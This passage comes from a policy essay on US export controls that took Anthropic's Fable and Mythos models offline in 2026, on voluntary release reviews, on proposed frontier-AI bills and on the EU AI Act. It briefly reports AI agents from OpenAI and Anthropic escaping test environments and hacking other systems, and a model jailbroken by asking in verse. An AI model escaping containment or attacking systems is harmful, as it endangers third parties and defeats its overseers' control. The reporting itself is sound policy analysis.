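Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said that the company was told in a 1 p.m. phone call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", without further details. Fortune (2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said that the company had no warning before the ultimatum. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario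 Amodei, refused to act. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026).

The 90-minute deadline passed with both models still online. The phone call seems to have been a demand without a legal order. The legal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. By about 10 p.m., nobody outside the company could use either model.

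The government therefore stopped a released model within about nine hours of the phone call and five hours of the letter. Neither a march-in nor an ordinary order under the Defense Production Act works nearly as fast.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. If a company in Ohio gives controlled technology or source code to an employee who is a French citizen, the rules treat this as an export to France (a "deemed export"), even though nothing has crossed a border. US permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

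Commerce usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter notifying it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

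Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick may have intended this. According to a reporter's post that Backlist copied, Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him that the ban meant the model could not remain available.

This control over domestic use depends on developers not checking their customers' citizenship. A company that had already checked could have kept serving Americans and permanent residents while it applied for a licence. If developers start checking, the next export letter may leave a dangerous model available to most of the American public.

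### Was the directive lawful?

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation under the Act that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia.

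The main objection is that using a model does not export it, because the user receives only an answer and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the Commerce Department's export bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that it did so because export controls had not traditionally covered such access.

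The government could reply in two ways. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. Access to a model can also leak technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts both. The letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that they would help to build. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes do this, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

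The directive's breadth is another weakness. The military intelligence ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians as fully as Russians, whether or not they had any link to intelligence work. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

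Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global.

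Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, and clearest over the weights. But a control on weights would have affected only foreign employees with access to them, and the public could have kept using both models. The part of the directive that removed Fable from the market had the weakest legal support.

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, D.C. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some government controls.

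No court appears to have ruled on the directive's legality. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that it is unlikely to start again. Officials' statements since then would make that hard to show.

A company that sues over an export control usually cannot rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets courts overturn an agency's arbitrary decisions, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from it. The company can still claim that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue just that officials judged the evidence badly.

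### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

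According to 9to5Mac's account of the June 30 letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing power for government tests, and prompt notice of serious ways around the safeguards. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and accepted that it would also block more harmless requests from programmers.

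The directive worked well for STOP, and negotiations over lifting it gave the government some of CHANGE and SEE, neither of which export law provides directly. It harmed RUN because the organisations that used Mythos to defend their networks lost access to it for two weeks.

It is less clear that the episode made anyone safer. Anthropic tested several other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at the company's request, also doubted the danger. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network would ask. Kessler testified that the government relied on its own evaluation of the models' risks, which it has not published.

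### A request to OpenAI

The government controlled the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through a request, without issuing an order. In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American developer before a launch.

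OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each company. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. But it called the preview the strongest route to a wider release within weeks.

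The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

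This was correct as a statement of law, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest products. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government had real but not formal authority over the release of GPT-5.6.

Kessler linked the voluntary scheme to the export controls in his July testimony. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the June order.

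### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the detailed framework for voluntary reviews by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those three, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the arrangement at a meeting on August 4. The White House decided to show the details only to participating companies and had not published them by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

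According to sources in another Axios article titled *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights. This is an odd choice for a safety review, because the government cannot recall published weights, so review before release matters most for open models. The administration might answer that closed models usually reach a new level of capability first, but this helps only if officials use the months before open models catch up to prepare.

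The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the government could publish its deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, and how to contest a decision without revealing anything about the tests.

In October, President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). A task force can coordinate agencies, but it cannot block a release unless one of them has the legal power to do so. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026). The administration can still use the export letter in the meantime. In June,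 an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government.

### Emergency brake or unaccountable licensing

Supporters of the June directive can argue that officials had an urgent warning and no better law to use. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026). The government removed the controls after 18 days. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this decision lacked a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

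The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public gets access, without clear authority from Congress. An administration could, for example, secretly name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's.

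Suspicion about the government's motives is understandable because Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. A White House official said the two matters were unrelated. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. That is consistent with retaliation, but also with the government's claim that no other model was comparable to Mythos.

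The emergency argument fits June 12 better than what followed. Officials had received a specific report about Fable, which was already in public use. With GPT-5.6, they acted like a licensing agency, asking for restrictions before the launch and approving customers one by one without disclosing a particular flaw. The directive also lacked the limits that usually come with emergency powers. It had no expiry date, and the government published neither its evidence nor the conditions for restoring access. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

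### Bills in Congress and the European rules

Three proposals in Congress would give release controls a clearer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale.

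| Design | Who decides | When the government can act | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | Commerce secretary | On finding a national security risk, by unpublished criteria | Narrow, because of the exemption for export controls |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New Commerce regulator | Before release, since an advanced model needs approval | Ordinary review, unless the final law limits it |
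| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | New Commerce regulator | On finding a model dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | The same |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New Commerce regulator, with evaluators inside the companies | On finding a model dangerous; it can also limit how fast capabilities grow | The same |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When a provider breaks its duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | EU courts |

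Of the three proposals, the MONITOR Act is most like a nuclear operating licence, because a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. Under the other two, the regulator would have to find a danger before acting, so hesitation like that at Davis-Besse would leave the public exposed to the danger.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the regulator to judge models without binding federal safety standards. The regulator could therefore respond to unforeseen dangers, but developers would still have trouble predicting decisions. They would at least know which official made each decision and under which law.

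The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Its evaluators would see models long before release, so it would do best on SEE. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and frontier developers replace their models several times in that time. The draft has one Republican backer. Like Sanders's bill, any of the three already before Congress will lapse in early January unless they pass first.

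A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would, as its name suggests, apply to models already running. The Center for American Progress mentions it alongside the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to address the problem. A shutdown power would have suited the Fable case, where the alarm came two days after launch. It would not work against published weights, so it could supplement a pre-release review but not replace it.

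The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet that threshold. The Commission can then demand documents, appoint independent experts and test the model, with access to its source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

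On paper, these powers cover STOP, CHANGE and SEE, and companies can challenge their use in court. They are slower to use than Lutnick's letter, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company first. They also apply only to the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

### Models that stay inside the company

A release rule does not cover a model that a developer never releases. Suppose the developer in the imagined venture cancels its launch when officials object, and instead uses thousands of copies of the model for its own research. A thief could still steal the weights, and the model could still attack other companies' computers, as OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face while still in development. Strict release rules may even encourage developers to keep models internal, because they can gain much of a model's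 value that way without waiting for approval.

The American measures of 2026 cover internal use only incidentally. Under the June order, the 30-day period for government access comes before a release to trusted partners, so a developer could use a model internally for months before that period began. The export directive applied inside Anthropic, but only to foreign employees, so American staff could legally have kept using both models for any purpose.

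The European rules have a similar gap. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to one of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, a developer's duties also do not apply when it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A company whose model writes the code for its products might have trouble meeting these conditions.

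The Commission may soon test these limits. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption protects the companies, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

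California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. A dangerous model could be in use for most of that period before the office learned of it, and the law does not give the office power to stop that use.

A federal law could close more of the gap by applying when a model reaches a certain level of capability, whether or not the developer plans to release it. It would need an exception for a small testing team, because nobody can measure a model's abilities without running it. The developer would then need approval to give the model to the rest of its staff or to let it work without close supervision. Regulators would have to review many more models, including some that the developer would have abandoned. Their reviews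 would also delay the company's research as well as its sales.

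## Whether more government control makes AI ventures safer

Giving a government more power over an AI venture makes the venture safer only if officials use the power well. The argument for stronger control rights has five premises:

1. Developers face pressures that lead them to take risks with other people's safety.
2. The state would weigh those risks better.
3. The state knows enough to judge them.
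4. The state would use its rights for safety.
5. The gain in safety outweighs the cost in investment and speed.

The case for a right to see test results depends on little more than the first of these premises, because officials who misread the results do limited harm. The case for a right to block releases or rewrite safeguards depends on all five.

### Do developers take risks with other people's safety?

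Suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn a developer $10 billion but would have a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the public should expect to lose from the release unless customers gain a great deal from it. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $5 billion, half of what they stand to gain.

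Developers also have reasons to be careful, including their reputation and the views of their own staff. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, although no one had ordered it to. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and a developer that pauses for long can fall behind competitors that keep training.

The premise that outsiders do not check developers' work very thoroughly seems well supported. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. That is an overstatement, since government institutes also test models, though mostly with the developers' consent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in models' safeguards.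 For example, academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by asking in verse.

### Would the state weigh the risks better?

A government answers to the people who would suffer from an AI disaster, and it doesn't have to launch a product to satisfy investors. But governments also compete with each other, and an official who fears losing to China may accept the same risk as an executive who fears losing to another company. The Center for American Progress quotes President Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

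Owning shares in a developer could worsen the government's judgment. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations and suppress competition. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They expect that if a public fund owned part of Nvidia, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

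The federal government already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profit through corporate income tax. A 5 percent stake would add a claim on 5 percent of the after-tax profit, bringing the government's total interest to about 25 percent. A 50 percent stake would bring it to about 60 percent. The 5 percent stake would therefore change the government's financial interest only modestly, although officials may care more about a share price they can see every day than about future tax receipts.

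Sanders and Schneier's main precedent is Norway. They argue that its sovereign wealth fund has not made the oil companies it invests in greener, and that dependence on those companies has held back the government's climate policy. But Norway's dependence comes mostly from taxing oil profits at 78 percent and from directly owning oil fields and most of the energy company Equinor, rather than from the fund's investments, which weakens the example. Sanders and Schneier would prefer that governments tax AI, for example through a levy on data centres' energy use, instead of owning it, but a government can also come to depend on tax revenue.

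The evidence is better on how regulators treat publicly owned organisations. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private organisations covered by the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The public ones broke the laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. However, the public organisations were mostly utilities and hospitals that local governments owned outright, so the study is weaker evidence of how a federal agency would regulate a company in which the government owns 5 percent.

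AI companies may also expect favours in return for shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the theory that OpenAI offered its stake to befriend Trump or win government contracts. Kalash thinks a small public stake could serve as "political insurance" against tougher regulation.

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) relays a reply from the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue that a stake created by Congress would be more transparent and accountable than the administration's own deals, and would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules would help if an official personally owned AI shares. But they normally cover private interests, so the government itself would still have an interest in a higher share price.

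Wu asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The two aims can conflict. Kalash wants a separate public fund to hold any stake, with capped or suspended votes and either no board seats or independent directors with a narrow financial mandate. The government would reduce its conflict of interest by giving up most of its control. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends", a reason to own shares even if they don't improve safety.

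The government is also a customer. An agency that relies on a model wants its supplier to stay in business and deliver new versions quickly. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use the company's model. In a government with all three roles, regulators may favor caution while buyers push for speed, and safety policy then depends on which office prevails.

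### Does the state know enough?

Britain has built substantial capacity to test AI models. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously led teams at AI companies, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, told The Star that she lies awake over how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

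The American testing centre is in a weaker position, although the US government has much more leverage over frontier developers. The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

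The centre may also be losing its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties could get test results to decision-makers faster, but they also make it easier for decision-makers to influence those results.

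According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's duties are not written into law. Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, and none worked at CAISI. CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

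A government can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In October, the company Scale published a test of AI risks in chemistry through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the test should help agencies judge models. But contractors can have conflicts of interest too. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators so they would depend less on the companies they assess.

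Better testing may improve decisions more than a stronger legal right would. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agency whose aims differ sharply from the developer's gets 44 percent of the possible benefit if it can properly examine one release in five. With the same legal right, it gets 65 percent if it can examine one in two.

Sanders and Schneier's "public option" could also build expertise. They want public institutions to develop and run their own models, as Swiss universities and public servants did with Apertus. They concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the leading models on performance, so it may put little pressure on private developers. But developers would find it harder to mislead people who had trained a model themselves.

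### Would the state use its power for safety?

The administration's June directive against Anthropic gives some support to the premise that more government control makes AI ventures safer. Officials who generally opposed regulation acted within a day of hearing about a possible danger, though it is unclear whether the danger was real.

Officials could also use the same power for other purposes. Loesel (2026) points out in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that officials who can block a developer's revenue can demand concessions. They might first ask for protections against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

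Loesel uses the example of China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. According to Loesel, officials then started withholding approval until models also matched the state's ideology, which turned registration into licensing.

The comparison has limits, because American developers can sue an administration before independent judges and invoke the First Amendment. These protections are weaker when the government acts through export controls or makes demands in private. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor that the president's family has invested in. It also thinks officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release, and points to the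 administration's order against "woke AI".

Supporters of stronger rights can reply that the risk of misuse already exists. The administration stopped two models and delayed a third without a licensing law, so a law with published rules might leave less room for abuse. This argument is persuasive if the new law replaces the existing powers, but if officials keep both, they can use whichever has fewer limits.

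Loesel prefers voluntary testing, in which developers give the centre access to significantly more capable models a few weeks before release. That would avoid most of the leverage, but a reckless developer could refuse.

A government may also want safeguards loosened, as the Pentagon did. Giving it only the right to delay a release is therefore safer than letting it rewrite safeguards, but officials could still delay a model until the developer removed refusals they disliked. Most proposals for restraining the government concern orders that keep models off the market and would do little about a contract that quietly weakens a model's safeguards. A law could therefore also require agencies to disclose any request to weaken a safeguard.

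### Is the gain worth the cost?

In the example with $20 billion of expected damage, a review that prevented a quarter of it would save the public $5 billion on average, so a delay that cost less than that would be worthwhile. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the same review would save only $50 million on average, and even a short delay might cost more. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, which is one reason people disagree about release controls even when they otherwise agree.

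Control rights can also deter partners. In 2025 South Korea tried to set up a National AI Computing Center, a data centre costing up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.8 billion at the time). It would belong to a joint company that was 51 percent publicly owned. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* reports that nobody bid in May, or in June when the ministry tried again.

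According to the Asia Business Daily, the terms also included an obligation to buy the public shares, with interest, when the joint company was wound up. According to Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*, the government could demand the purchase. A corporate finance official told Bizhankook that a company might have to pay far more than the shares were worth. Companies also worried that the state would run the project through its majority stake, and that the joint company could become a public institution.

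The ministry changed the terms in September 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*).

| Term | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of the joint company | 51 percent | Below 30 percent |
| Duty to buy out the public shares | Yes | Removed |
| Korean AI chips | 50 percent by 2030 | No quota; bidders propose their own plans |
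| Possible status as a public institution | Yes | Ruled out |
| Investment tax credit | 1–10 percent | 15–25 percent |

A consortium led by Samsung SDS, an IT company, made the only bid. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* reports that the ministry signed the agreements on May 11, 2026, more than eight months after it originally planned to choose an operator. Public investors are putting in 116 billion won of the venture's 400 billion won in capital, or 29 percent.

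It is hard to tell how much the public majority mattered, because the ministry changed so many terms at once. The buyout duty was a financial risk that could have put companies off even if the state had owned only 10 percent. A professor quoted by Bizhankook also blamed a shortage of people who know how to build such centres. None of the terms concerned model safety, so companies' refusal of a package of public control and private liability does not show that they would refuse a veto over dangerous releases.

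Giving up control also had a drawback for the ministry. When construction began in August 2026, it had not settled how much of the computing power would go to public users. According to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026), the joint company and its partners will negotiate this later, because the centre operates as a private business.

Korean companies could avoid the terms by not bidding. A law that covers every developer is harder to avoid and doesn't put careful companies at a disadvantage, though it may still discourage investment or push it abroad.

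Government control can also drive away foreign customers. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) argues that distrust of governments is likely to increase demand for homegrown technology, and that some companies may promise customers that no government will cut them off. The June directive is a good example for those companies to cite.

### Restraining the government

Most proposed remedies accept that the government needs some power over dangerous models and try to limit how it uses that power.

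| Remedy | What it would improve | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the roles | A regulator would have less reason to protect the state's investment | All the offices may still answer to one president |
| Publish the criteria | Developers and courts could spot unequal treatment | Vague criteria permit almost anything, and precise ones help developers evade the tests |
| Set time limits | A restriction would lapse unless officials justified it | Officials can renew it, or run out of time on a hard case |
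| Allow court review | An independent judge could demand evidence | Judges tend to defer on national security and may lack technical knowledge |
| Require Congress's consent | One administration could not keep a restriction in place alone | Congress is slow and often divided |

In the United States, separating the roles would have to start with the Commerce Department, which holds the government's Intel shares, runs export controls and houses the testing centre. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests a sovereign wealth fund to oversee federal stakes more professionally. This would take the shares away from the regulator, but the fund would reinvest its gains in new companies, so the wider government would still have an interest in their growth.

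The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override restrictions on models. But since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally been unable to cancel an executive action without passing a new law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency declaration over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. A rule that ended restrictions unless Congress approved them would be a much stronger check than a right to override them.

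These remedies could make the government too slow in a real emergency if they all applied from the first hour. A law could avoid this by requiring more justification as time passes. For example, officials could give the developer a written finding and then restrict a model for up to 14 days. They would need a judge's approval to continue after that, and Congress's approval after 90 days. Under these rules, the government could still have taken Fable offline on June 12, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence before the end of the month.
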